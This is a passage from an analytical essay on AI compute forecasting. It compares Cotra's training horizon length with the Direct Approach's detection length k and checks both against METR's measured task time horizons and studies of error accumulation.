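The ten words add 6.4 nats in total. The forecast's central target of 0.0044 nats per token allows about 25 nats over the whole paper. A model could therefore meet the target while guessing at every decisive step, as long as its ordinary wording was good enough.

A judge who followed the argument would usually catch this model at its first wrong word, on average about 1,100 tokens into the paper. The formula gives 21,000 tokens because it assumes that she overlooks 98% of all evidence, whether it concerns a choice of adjective or the direction of an effect. So k as Barnett and Besiroglu define it would reveal this model's problem, but k as they calculate it would not.

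Errors of every kind, including these, must eventually disappear as loss approaches its minimum. But guaranteeing less than one such guess per paper from the average loss alone would require a target about 39 times lower, which takes roughly 10¹⁰ times as much compute. This is a worst case, and real models may well learn to reason correctly long before they perfect their wording. But the scaling law describes only the total loss, so it can't be used to predict which errors disappear first.

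Sempere raises a related doubt about whether the ergodicity assumption holds for texts that contain new discoveries. He also asks which texts it is supposed to cover, since a model can't train on papers nobody has written yet. He still considers the assumption a respectable simplification, and says he hasn't thought about it enough to be sure.

One reader of Barnett's original post argued that the assumption makes the forecast too early. The reader reasoned that what people write depends on events outside the text, so a model that sees only the text may learn the wrong causes. If so, programming and mathematics should advance faster than other fields, because a model can easily act in those fields and see the results.

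### Whether passing for an expert implies competence

Barnett and Besiroglu defend the competence premise by arguing that any flaw that mattered would reveal the model to the judge. This is convincing for an ideal judge, who sees every difference, but weaker for the judge in the forecast, who notices about 2% of the evidence. If some of what she overlooks concerns whether the results are correct, a model could fool her and still be a poor scientist. The forecast could instead require the model to fool an ideal judge for 21,000 tokens, but with the published constants this would raise the requirement from about 10³⁵ to 10⁴⁶ FLOP. The lower figure assumes that whatever human experts miss doesn't matter for the work.

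The competence a model needs to pass also depends on whom it imitates. GPT-4.5 played a teenager under instructions not to show broad knowledge of the world, so its passing is no evidence that it could pass as a chemist. The Direct Approach avoids this problem by comparing the model with experts at the relevant task. But it needs judges who can assess that task, and neither the chat tests nor the magazine-article tests measured that ability.

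A model can be competent even when judges can tell its output from a human's, as Barnett and Besiroglu concede with their Go example. Chat models are a more familiar example. The frequent users mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations, followed by sentence structure, in 36%. Russell and colleagues didn't check the articles for factual accuracy because it didn't seem to be an important clue for the judges. An article can be correct and useful even if it overuses "crucial", and someone who asks a model to repair a program has little reason to care about the style of its explanation.

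Barnett and Besiroglu reply that k gives only an upper bound on the requirement, which answers the objection from chat models. If a model becomes transformative while its style still makes it detectable, the true requirement was below the bound.

But the reply makes k less useful for measuring progress. After a chat model has learned to predict human text, developers train it further, partly to make it more helpful, and this can also make its style easier to recognise. A company could therefore release a more useful model with a lower k. Tests of the predicted relation between loss and k should use models trained only to predict text, since the scaling law describes those.

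The reply also doesn't help if the judge misses errors that matter. A model could then reach the required k without being competent, and the compute estimate could be too low to serve as an upper bound.

Readers of Barnett's post raised several other objections to inferring competence from text. One asked why a loss near the human level should indicate human reasoning, when people are probably worse than any GPT model at predicting the next token. Barnett answered that the method depends on whether people can distinguish long outputs, which is a different skill from predicting tokens.

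The same reader objected that loss on internet text might not match loss on scientific papers. Another worried that training on more data unrelated to science could keep lowering the average loss without improving scientific ability. Barnett agreed that the available scaling law might be a poor guide to science, and said he would use a better one if he had it. Epoch AI gives the same caveat about its interactive model, so the objection remains unanswered until someone measures a scaling law for scientific work.

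A harder objection is that important new papers go beyond everything already written, so a model could imitate existing papers very well and still only be good at restating what people already know. Barnett replied that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, and that GPT-3.5 could already produce novel results such as poems. The poems show that a model can write something that wasn't in its training data, but they are much weaker evidence that it could make a discovery, because a poem doesn't have to be true. Another reader suggested testing this more directly by giving a model only what Newton knew before his laws of motion and seeing whether it finds them.

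Others pointed out that science requires experiments as well as text. Barnett accepted this and said the method aims to predict when language models will reason at a human level over long sequences. He had assumed without argument that transformative AI would follow, an assumption he also called questionable, and he suggested combining the method with a broader model of how AI affects the economy. So even with a correct k, the method would estimate only the compute needed for a model that reasons well, and a forecaster would need a separate argument that such a model is enough to transform the world.

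Sempere called the approach elegant, wondered why the reports Open Philanthropy had commissioned hadn't tried it, and recommended publication. He thought most of the uncertainty would come from whether scaling laws continue to hold, and noted that the law has many adjustable constants. He also wanted the paper to make clearer that its result is a conditional forecast of an upper bound. He thought it would be a valuable input to other forecasts, even for someone who didn't think it was enough on its own.

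## Whether the two lengths correspond

H and k are both amounts of data needed to answer a question with a chosen level of confidence. H is the amount needed to tell whether a small change improved a model, and k is the amount needed to tell whether a person or a model wrote a text.

No author seems to have compared the two lengths directly. *Now this is forecasting*, an introduction to the Direct Approach, refers readers to a post by Zershaaneh Qureshi, but that post compares the Direct Approach and biological anchors as forecasting methods, alongside expert surveys and other models. Barnett's comparison is mostly about which method is simpler and easier to test. The arguments for and against correspondence are therefore inferred from the definitions, and the calculations that combine numbers from both forecasts have no published source.

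### The same test in two settings

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a change raised a game-playing model's chance of winning from 50% to 51%. She can work exactly as the ideal judge of a text does. Each win multiplies the odds that the change worked by 1.02, and each loss multiplies them by 0.98. If the change did work, the average evidence per game is:

0.51 × ln(1.02) + 0.49 × ln(0.98) ≈ 0.0002 nats

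For 90% confidence she needs 1.76 / 0.0002, or 8,800 games. (The earlier figure of 20,000 games with each version was higher because that developer also had to measure the old version, and wanted to be surer.) The formula is the one that gives the ideal judge's k:

data needed = constant for the confidence level / average evidence per sample

Liu points out that the judge needs to know only the ratio between how often the two writers use a word, not the frequencies themselves. Similarly, the developer can compare two versions of a model without knowing how good either could become.

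Both the judge and the developer need about four times as much data to detect a difference half as large. If the model that writes "yes" 75% of the time improves to 62.5%, halfway to the human rate, the ideal judge needs about 56 tokens instead of 13.

Evidence that appears only rarely also lengthens both tests, and misleading evidence can produce the wrong verdict in either.

When a model learns by imitating text, the connection is even closer. If the developer of the model that writes "yes" 75% of the time wants to know whether slightly lowering that percentage would help, she can measure the loss on human text, where half the words are "yes". Each "no" is evidence for the change and each "yes" is evidence against it, but a "no" counts three times as much because the model gave it a third as much probability as "yes". After six or seven words, her answer will be right about 90% of the time.

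Suppose training has brought the model down to 51%. The developer needs about 4,100 words to tell whether moving closer to 50% would help. The ideal judge needs 8,800 words to identify the model, by the same arithmetic as in the game example. Both amounts are more than 600 times larger than before, and the developer's is still about half the judge's. For any model close to human writing, the developer needs roughly 0.82 / KL words and the judge 1.76 / KL, as long as the change moves the model straight towards the human probabilities.

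If H were simply the developer's amount of data, H and k would differ only by a constant factor, at least for a model that imitates text and a judge who overlooks nothing.

### Where the correspondence fails

H describes the training problem in Cotra's formula, whereas k describes the finished model in the Direct Approach. Cotra's formula counts one token as one sample for any language model, whether poor or nearly perfect. As a model gets better and improvements become harder to find, the number of samples goes up, but H stays at about one token. Chinchilla has a k of about 350 tokens for a judge with S = 50, and the transformative model in the Direct Approach would have a k of about 21,000, but both train with the same H.

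This also means that some difficulties affect only H. The Direct Approach cannot represent the instability that Kim and colleagues found in training on longer tasks, because its scaling law includes the amount of data but not how often the developer gives feedback.

H and k also differ in what does the detecting. H depends on the training process detecting an improvement, while k depends on a reader's judgment. Worse detection has opposite effects on the two compute estimates. Noisier feedback raises H, so the model needs more training. A less attentive reader raises the k of every model, so a model can reach the required k with less training. If H and k were the same length, worse detection would move both estimates in the same direction.

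The hypotheses also differ. A developer compares two versions of a model, while a reader compares the model with a human expert. The developer can therefore make the comparison even for a task that no person can perform, but k depends on having an expert to compare with. Once a model is better than the expert, a further improvement can make it easier to tell apart from the expert, which lowers k even though the developer would correctly judge that the change helped.

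The nearest thing to H in the Direct Approach is the k the forecaster requires, rather than the k a particular model has. A forecaster assigns both H and the required k to a job before anyone has trained a model to do it.

Even so, the required k and H enter the calculation in different places. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes H as a multiplier in the scaling law, so a longer H means each sample takes more compute. The required k determines how low the loss must be, so a longer k requires both a larger model and more data.

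This difference comes from Barnett's reason for introducing k. Cotra had considered extrapolating AI progress directly, without reference to the brain, but thought it was too unclear what quantity to extrapolate. Barnett chose the loss of language models, and then needed k to say what loss would be low enough. Biological anchors instead takes its standard from the size of the brain, and uses H to estimate how much data a model of that size needs.

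### Long coherence with a one-token horizon

Horizon length (H) and detection length (k) seem to complement each other. In next-token training, the model gets feedback on every token, so the Direct Approach resembles the short-horizon anchor. It uses k to account for the need to stay coherent over long texts.

With H at one token, Cotra's central values give about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP for a brain-based model. For a judge with S = 53, the published Chinchilla law implies that a language model making the best use of that much compute has a k of about 4,000 tokens, which is shorter than an average scientific paper.

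Raising k from 4,000 to 21,000 takes about 50,000 times as much compute. In biological anchors, lengthening H from one token to 50,000 tokens, or a little over four hours, would produce the same increase. A forecaster who thinks longer coherence makes research much harder to learn can express this with either a larger k or a longer H.

H is only approximately one token for text. Cotra gave that figure for writing grammatical English that vaguely makes sense. She notes that language modelling also involves patterns over much longer stretches, such as keeping a character's description consistent throughout a novel. The model still gets immediate feedback on consistency when it predicts a token that depends on the earlier description. But few tokens depend on it, so the model gets less feedback on consistency than on grammar.

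Feedback on each token also doesn't limit a model to thinking about the next token. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that this kind of training isn't "cognitively myopic", a term that means the model doesn't consider the future at all. A model can learn to prepare for later text because doing so improves its predictions.

Other researchers doubt that next-token training can teach everything that a high k requires. They focus on teacher forcing, where the model always continues the real text during training and never its own attempt. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) argue that teacher forcing can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor at all for certain kinds of task.

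For example, the author of a detective story has already planted the clues, so a model trained on such stories could learn to follow clues to the culprit without learning to plan them.

Such a failure could matter even if it were rare. If it adds 5 nats to the model's loss once every thousand tokens, it adds an average of 0.005 nats per token, which is more than the 0.0044 that the Direct Approach allows at its central values. If more data doesn't correct the failure, the model never reaches the required k, and the developer has to train it in some other way, probably with a longer horizon.

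Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* that next-token prediction struggles with long-horizon reasoning, planning and creative writing. Training a model to predict several tokens at once helps somewhat, but they found that it mostly captures short-range patterns. They propose training models to predict summaries of the text to come. If coherence over long text needs methods like this, a forecaster can't assume that H stays at one token and that k alone accounts for the coherence.

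Imitation training is another reason to think of the two lengths as complements. One of Cotra's ways to shorten H is to train a model to behave in ways that are "hard to distinguish" from an expert's, which is also what a high k means. If the two lengths were the same quantity, this training would both raise and lower it.

Cotra adds that the feedback could come from a separate model, called a discriminator, which predicts how far each action departs from what a person would do.

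H and k would be much closer if the developer used the discriminator differently. Suppose it read 21,000 tokens of the model's work and then gave a single verdict, which was the model's only feedback. Each sample would then last 21,000 tokens, so H would be about as long as the required k. The lengths would match because the detection test would be the training signal, which it isn't in next-token training.

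### Counting the same difficulty twice

A forecaster who puts both lengths into one model can easily count the need for long coherence twice. Suppose she believes research requires several hours of coherent work. She sets k to 21,000 tokens, which gives about 10³⁵ FLOP. She then multiplies this by an H of 8.8 hours, or about 100,000 tokens, and gets 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

She has now used the same belief about research both to lower the target loss and to lengthen the samples. Multiplying would make sense only if the model needed as many separate pieces of feedback as before but got only one every 8.8 hours. In next-token training, it gets feedback on every token.

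A forecaster can still use both lengths if they stand for different difficulties. A developer might first train a model on text until it reaches the required k, and then train it on something that text doesn't teach, such as running experiments, where feedback comes only after several hours. The forecaster should then add the compute for the two phases, as Villalobos suggested for training with several horizons.

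The second phase could be surprisingly cheap. The model in the central forecast has about 4 × 10¹⁵ parameters, so training it on one sample of 100,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A million such samples would add 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10³⁵. The second phase would cost as much as the first only if it needed about 40 trillion samples. (It might still take too long in practice, since experiments don't run faster because a model does.)

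A forecaster can also leave the difficulty out. If she sets H to one token because developers train on text, and uses brain size as her only standard, her estimate doesn't depend on how long research takes. She then has to believe that a brain-sized model will learn long-range skills anyway.

Averaging two separate forecasts avoids the multiplication but can still give one belief too much influence. If the forecaster chose both H and k by thinking about how long research takes, a mistake about that affects both forecasts, and their agreement isn't independent evidence.

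Barnett hoped the Direct Approach could supplement biological anchors, even if it couldn't replace it. One reader of his post thought the most useful part of biological anchors was its division of the problem into compute requirements, computing prices and spending. The reader thought Barnett's estimate could supply the requirements, and got dates from 2029 to 2044 by entering 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP into Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff. Using the estimate this way doesn't count anything twice, because k replaces H instead of adding to it.

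### Converting tokens into subjective time

Cotra puts the time to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens at 3,000 years. This implies a reading speed of about 3.2 tokens per second, which can be used to convert k into the units of H.

| Text | Tokens | Subjective time | Cotra's range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required k, 15th percentile | 3,129 | 16 minutes | Short, near the upper end |
| Average scientific paper | 5,600 | 29 minutes | Medium |
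| Required k, median | 21,000 | 1.8 hours | Medium |
| Text as long as Cotra's median medium horizon | 100,000 | 8.8 hours | Medium |
| Required k, 85th percentile | 141,714 | 12 hours | Medium |

The percentiles come from Barnett and Besiroglu. Their median k falls inside the medium range, to which Cotra gave the most weight. This is weak evidence that the two methods independently arrive at the same length, because the medium range covers every text from about 3,200 to 3.2 million tokens. Anyone who chooses k by thinking about scientific papers is very likely to pick a value in that range.

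The result also depends on which human speed the forecaster uses. Cotra elsewhere gives the average reading speed as about four words per second, at which reading 21,000 tokens would take 1.1 hours. Typing them at a good speed of slightly more than one word per second would take about four hours.

Whether the forecaster counts the time to read a paper or the time to do the research matters far more. If a scientist works 1,000 hours on an average paper, 21,000 tokens represent about 3,750 hours of work, or over 13 million seconds, which is in Cotra's long range. Reading speed is the natural choice for a model that learns from finished papers, but if the model has to learn by doing the research itself, working time seems closer to what Cotra means by the length of a sample.

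The estimates of compute and training data are also close. The central values in the Direct Approach give roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, and Cotra's median for the medium range is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, Cotra's median is enough for about 3 × 10¹⁸ subjective seconds, or 10¹⁹ tokens, compared with 5 × 10¹⁸ tokens in the Direct Approach.

But the two calculations divide this data differently. In biological anchors, it consists of about 10¹⁴ samples of 8.8 hours each. In the Direct Approach, every token is a sample, so there are about 50,000 times as many samples.

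The agreement also disappears if the forecaster uses the same length in both methods. At 8.8 hours, or 100,000 tokens, biological anchors still gives 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, while the Direct Approach gives about 3 × 10³⁹. If H and k measured the same length, the two estimates should agree best when H and k are equal.

The estimates also disagree if the forecaster keeps k at 21,000 and uses the re-fitted scaling law, which gives 3 × 10³² FLOP. Barnett's own estimate, from the comments on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, is about 10³² FLOP, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. Cotra's figure is within one standard deviation of it, but that range runs from about 10²⁹ to 10³⁵ FLOP.

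### Cases that separate the lengths

For many everyday tasks, H and k both grow with the length of the task, which may be why they seem interchangeable. A five-minute customer-service call contains about 1,000 tokens of speech. A forecaster might set k to that length, requiring the model to pass for a human agent throughout the call. Cotra's conservative value for H is also the length of a call, though her best guess is substantially shorter. The conservative H matches k only because the forecaster took both from the call.

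Suppose the most important decisions in founding a company fill only 2,000 tokens, but it takes ten years to find out whether they were good. With k at 2,000, the Direct Approach gives about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With H at ten years, biological anchors gives about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP, ten orders of magnitude more.

One could object that k should cover everything the founder writes. At 3,000 words a day for ten years, that is about 15 million tokens, for which the Direct Approach gives more than 10⁵³ FLOP. Neither figure is believable, because the amount of text a founder writes has little to do with how hard it is to learn to found a company.

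A reader of Barnett's post made a similar point about physics. Equations that describe the world are usually short, but finding one may require keeping many things in mind, so the horizon could be much longer than the equation. This suggests that the length of a paper is a poor measure of the thinking behind it, though the reader wasn't sure whether the reasoning carried over from people to models.

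A model might write a 100,000-word novel whose only error is that a character who died in the third chapter is alive in the last. A reader has to get through nearly the whole book before noticing the error, so k is about 130,000 tokens. H can still be about one token, because if the model gives a dead character's name too much probability while training on real novels, training on the actual next word corrects the error immediately.

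If the developer instead trained the model only on readers' verdicts on whole novels, H would be about 12 hours at Cotra's reading rate. The finished novel could be identical, in which case k would not change.

A grandmaster might recognise a very strong chess engine after 30 moves (a k of 30), because no person plays like that, but need 250 moves to recognise a program that imitates grandmasters (a k of 250). If k measured how far ahead a player can plan, the imitator would be the better planner, even if the engine beat it in every game. The engine's H depends on how it learned, for example from the results of whole games or from a search after each move, and its unusual style has no effect on H.

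## Measured task lengths as a check on both quantities

Nobody can measure H or k for a transformative model before one exists, but METR, which evaluates AI models, regularly measures models' task time horizons. A model's task time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. If H or k reflects task length, the growth of this horizon is evidence about that quantity.

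### What METR measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of results, describes the method. METR pays specialists to do over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of most tasks is the average time taken by the people who succeeded, and METR estimates the rest. An AI agent, a model with software that lets it use tools, then attempts each task about six times. METR fits a curve of success against the logarithm of task length, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

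Using an enlarged set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to a fifth. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, was at least 16 hours.

METR warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To locate the 50% point, it needs tasks that a model often fails, and the strongest models fail few of the tasks it has. Some shorter horizons are also very uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

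METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out that November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

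Like k, the task horizon describes a finished model. But METR scores results automatically, so an obviously artificial style doesn't lower a model's score. A stricter standard also lengthens k but shortens the task horizon. In Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% made horizons four to six times shorter.

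METR's test doesn't examine how a model learned, so two models with very different values of H could have the same task horizon.

The task horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model spends on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

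Horizons vary a lot between kinds of work. METR notes in its list of the measure's limitations that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. METR's tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do two days of an experienced employee's work.

### A constant chance of failure

Why should a model that can do an eight-hour task fail at a sixteen-hour one? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time. If that rate is λ, the horizon for a success rate s is:

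horizon = ln(1/s) / λ

At 50% success, the horizon is 0.69/λ, where λ is the failure rate, so halving λ doubles the horizon. Similarly, k is a constant divided by the KL divergence. Both lengths are inversely proportional to an average rate of error.

Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. On this account, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth as long. An AI model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could then do only tasks of up to 14 minutes with 99% reliability.

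Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, describes a more general version that is closer to language-model loss. The chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of doing each necessary step well enough, given success so far. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of surprisals:

chance of success = exp(−sum of the steps' surprisals)

Cross-entropy loss is also an average surprisal, but it measures how well the model predicts the exact wording of a text, while Ududec's surprisals concern only whether the model does each step well enough.

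This suggests a one-way relation between the two lengths. If an expert always succeeds at a task of n tokens and a model succeeds with probability q, a success gives an ideal judge ln(1/q) nats of evidence that the expert did the task. This can't exceed the average evidence in the whole text, n × KL, so q is at least exp(−n × KL). The model's 50% horizon must therefore be at least 0.69/KL tokens.

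At the Direct Approach's central target of 0.0044 nats per token, the guaranteed horizon is only about 160 tokens, even though the human judge's k is 21,000. The actual horizon could be far longer, because most of the remaining loss may concern style. A long horizon does not guarantee a high k, since a competent model can still have a low one.

### When errors lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same relation for separate steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is:

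steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore mean a tenfold increase in the length of task a model can do.

One experiment tested whether step accuracy stays constant. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each of a set of common words. On each turn it sees one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must be an error in carrying out the instructions.

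All but the two smallest models got the first step right every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant error rate doesn't hold here.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell somewhat even when all the earlier answers were correct, which suggests that long inputs alone reduce accuracy. It fell further as the share of errors rose. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its input contains its own earlier ones, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long inputs better but still made more mistakes when the input contained errors.

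Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained them to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or that removing earlier reasoning from the input helped. So the constant rate may be a better approximation for newer models. But the experiment uses one very simple operation, and real agents can often notice and undo a mistake.

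METR's own data at first seemed to show the opposite pattern, in which the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis after a more flexible curve fitted the data better. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the rate is constant and lower if the rate falls. The fitted value was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

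But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate with a half-life of 10 minutes, and the other half have a half-life of 1,000 minutes. Average success is about 75% at 10 minutes, 47% at 100 and 25% at 1,000. The overall failure rate seems to fall only because success on the longer tasks comes almost entirely from the easy half. The measured tasks do seem to differ like this. Among those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

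*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual success curve can't distinguish these explanations, but repeated attempts can, under some assumptions. If each task has a constant failure rate, two attempts at one-hour tasks should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. If both succeed more often, the risk rises with length.

Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. In the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had measured or estimated the human times. A rising rate could mean that errors accumulate, as in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, or that human time understates how much harder long tasks are for AI. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

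### Whether k could have grown as fast

In the Direct Approach, k grows as effective compute to the power 0.154. If training compute grows about fivefold a year and better algorithms make each FLOP three to six times as effective each year, effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold a year, and k should grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year. That factor would be 1.4 with the 10.7-fold growth in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, or 1.6 to 1.8 with 15- to 30-fold growth and the re-fitted Chinchilla constants.

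Task horizons have grown much faster. The doubling times below come from METR's January 2026 estimates, which predate the March correction. The last column uses the published exponents to show how much effective compute would have to grow each year for k to grow as fast as task horizons.

| Period | Horizon doubling time | Horizon growth per year | Compute growth needed for k to keep pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
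| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | about 4,000-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | about 300,000-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | about 100 million-fold |

In the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew about 61-fold. Over the same period, k should only have roughly tripled.

Faster algorithmic progress explains little of the gap. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. If the pace of algorithmic progress doubled everywhere, from sixfold to 36-fold a year, k would grow only about 2.2-fold.

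A failure rate that falls during a task wouldn't explain it either. With a shape parameter of 0.6, halving the risk throughout a task multiplies the horizon by 3.2 instead of 2. If the risk fell each year as fast as k is supposed to grow, horizons would grow 2.0- to 2.4-fold a year. That is closer to the observed growth, but Zhao's results cast doubt on the falling rate, and a rate that rises during a task would widen the gap.

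Some of the measured growth may come from using human time as the unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 human minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, and by Lee's account o1, released in December 2024, reached 40 minutes. The growth between these two models probably overstates how much the models improved.

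Progress on everyday work may also be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), a critique of forecasts based on METR's chart, compares those forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own research work. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. This weakens the case for treating METR's growth rate as the growth rate of useful ability, though it doesn't make k a better measure of that ability.

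The comparison is strong evidence against treating k as proportional to the length of task a model can do. It doesn't refute the predicted relation between k and loss, because nobody has tracked k across the same models. The measured task lengths and the predicted relation could both be right if the task horizon grew roughly as the cube of k, but nothing in the Direct Approach predicts this.

Reinforcement learning can lengthen the task horizon without improving the text prediction that the Chinchilla law describes, so the rapid growth since 2024 is a poor test of the law. But *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a post about METR's enlarged task set, puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year. That is still well above 1.5 to 1.7, and recent reinforcement learning can't explain this earlier gap.

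The results also fit Barnett and Besiroglu's claim that their estimate is an upper bound, because task horizons have grown faster than k should have grown. The true compute requirement might be below that bound, and how far below depends partly on how closely METR's tasks resemble transformative work.

### Whether long tasks needed long training

AI Futures Project points out that a poor human programmer writes bad short programs as well as bad long ones, whereas an AI agent may do well on short tasks and get hopelessly confused on long ones. It uses Cotra's H to explain why models have this horizon. Developers train models mainly on short tasks, which need few resources and are easy to grade, and a model can't practise founding a company a billion times. People, by contrast, have some experience of long projects, learn from fewer examples and inherit the results of evolution.

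Under this explanation, H is a cause of the task horizon, but the two lengths can differ. AI Futures Project notes that Cotra's definition differs from its own, which comes from the researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo compares an AI system with people who have a certain amount of time for a task. For example, a one-month AGI would outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month to work on the task.

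In 2025, AI Futures Project guessed that training was about 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Suppose these are shares of samples, the coding problems and essays last five minutes each, and everything else lasts an hour. The average H is then about one minute, well within Cotra's short range. If a 16-hour horizon required training samples of 16 hours, H and the compute estimate for a model of the same size would both be about 900 times larger.

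Growth rates alone don't rule out such a requirement. On the assumptions above, effective compute has grown 15- to 30-fold a year, while task horizons have grown 3.6-fold a year since 2019. Developers could have had enough compute for samples that grew in proportion to the horizon, at least until horizons began to grow faster. But most training seems to have consisted of much shorter samples, which is evidence against the requirement.

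One interpretation is that skills learned from short samples generalise to long tasks. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both had perfect accuracy on the first step. The larger models did this without special training on long versions of the task. If programming works similarly, a model could progress from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take hours mainly by making fewer mistakes per step, while H stayed short. The growth in horizons before 2024 supports this interpretation, since reinforcement learning on long tasks mostly came later.

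The rival interpretation is that longer-horizon reinforcement learning caused much of the growth in task lengths. In the passage that AI Futures Project quotes, METR's researchers suggest that the faster growth since 2024 may come from rewarding models for the outcomes of many sequential actions. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, could carry out about 200 steps in one turn, while DeepSeek-V3 failed at two steps when it had to answer immediately. That comparison exaggerates the effect of training because R1 could write out its reasoning, but R1 still did substantially better than V3 when both could write out their reasoning.

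The weak results on judgment in METR's November update fit the second interpretation better. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to use for choosing a research direction. If general skill from predicting text explained most of the progress, that skill should have carried over better to such choices. But judgment may be harder to learn from text, or may require knowledge that people seldom write down.

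METR's list of limitations gives another reason for caution. Tasks like METR's can be graded by a computer, which also makes them the easiest to train on. A model may have a long horizon on them because it practised similar tasks, and the result would then be weaker evidence that short training generalises.

Even if reinforcement learning was essential, developers may not have needed samples as long as METR's tasks. An agent takes fewer actions than a person on many of these tasks, so one that takes a programmer four hours may give a model much less than four subjective hours of experience. Models could also have trained on tasks of a few minutes and generalised to longer ones, which would combine the two interpretations.

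If training on short tasks generalises to longer ones, a forecaster can keep H near the bottom of Cotra's range even as models take on longer work. If models need practice at each new length, reinforcement learning will become more expensive as tasks get longer. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. A slowdown then would be consistent with models needing practice at each new length, but it could also happen because developers had already made the easiest improvements.

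A better test would be to train copies of one pretrained model with the same compute, each on tasks up to a different maximum length, and compare their horizons. Kim and colleagues did something similar with small models and puzzles. METR's series can't replace such a test because it doesn't include the lengths of the tasks each model trained on.

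## How uncertainty about each length widens the compute estimate

Nobody knows H or k precisely, so a forecaster has to give each a range. The exponent on the length then determines how wide the resulting range of compute is.

### From a range of lengths to a range of compute

On a logarithmic scale, the spread in compute equals the spread in the length times the length's exponent. That exponent is 1 for H and about 6.5 for k under the published Chinchilla law. A tenfold range for H therefore widens the compute estimate by a factor of ten, and a tenfold range for k by a factor of about three million.

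When several inputs are uncertain, some of their errors cancel, so the combined range is narrower than the sum of the individual ranges. If the inputs are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the centre. On a bell curve, about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre and 90% within 1.64. All the standard deviations below are in orders of magnitude.

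### The spread from k and S

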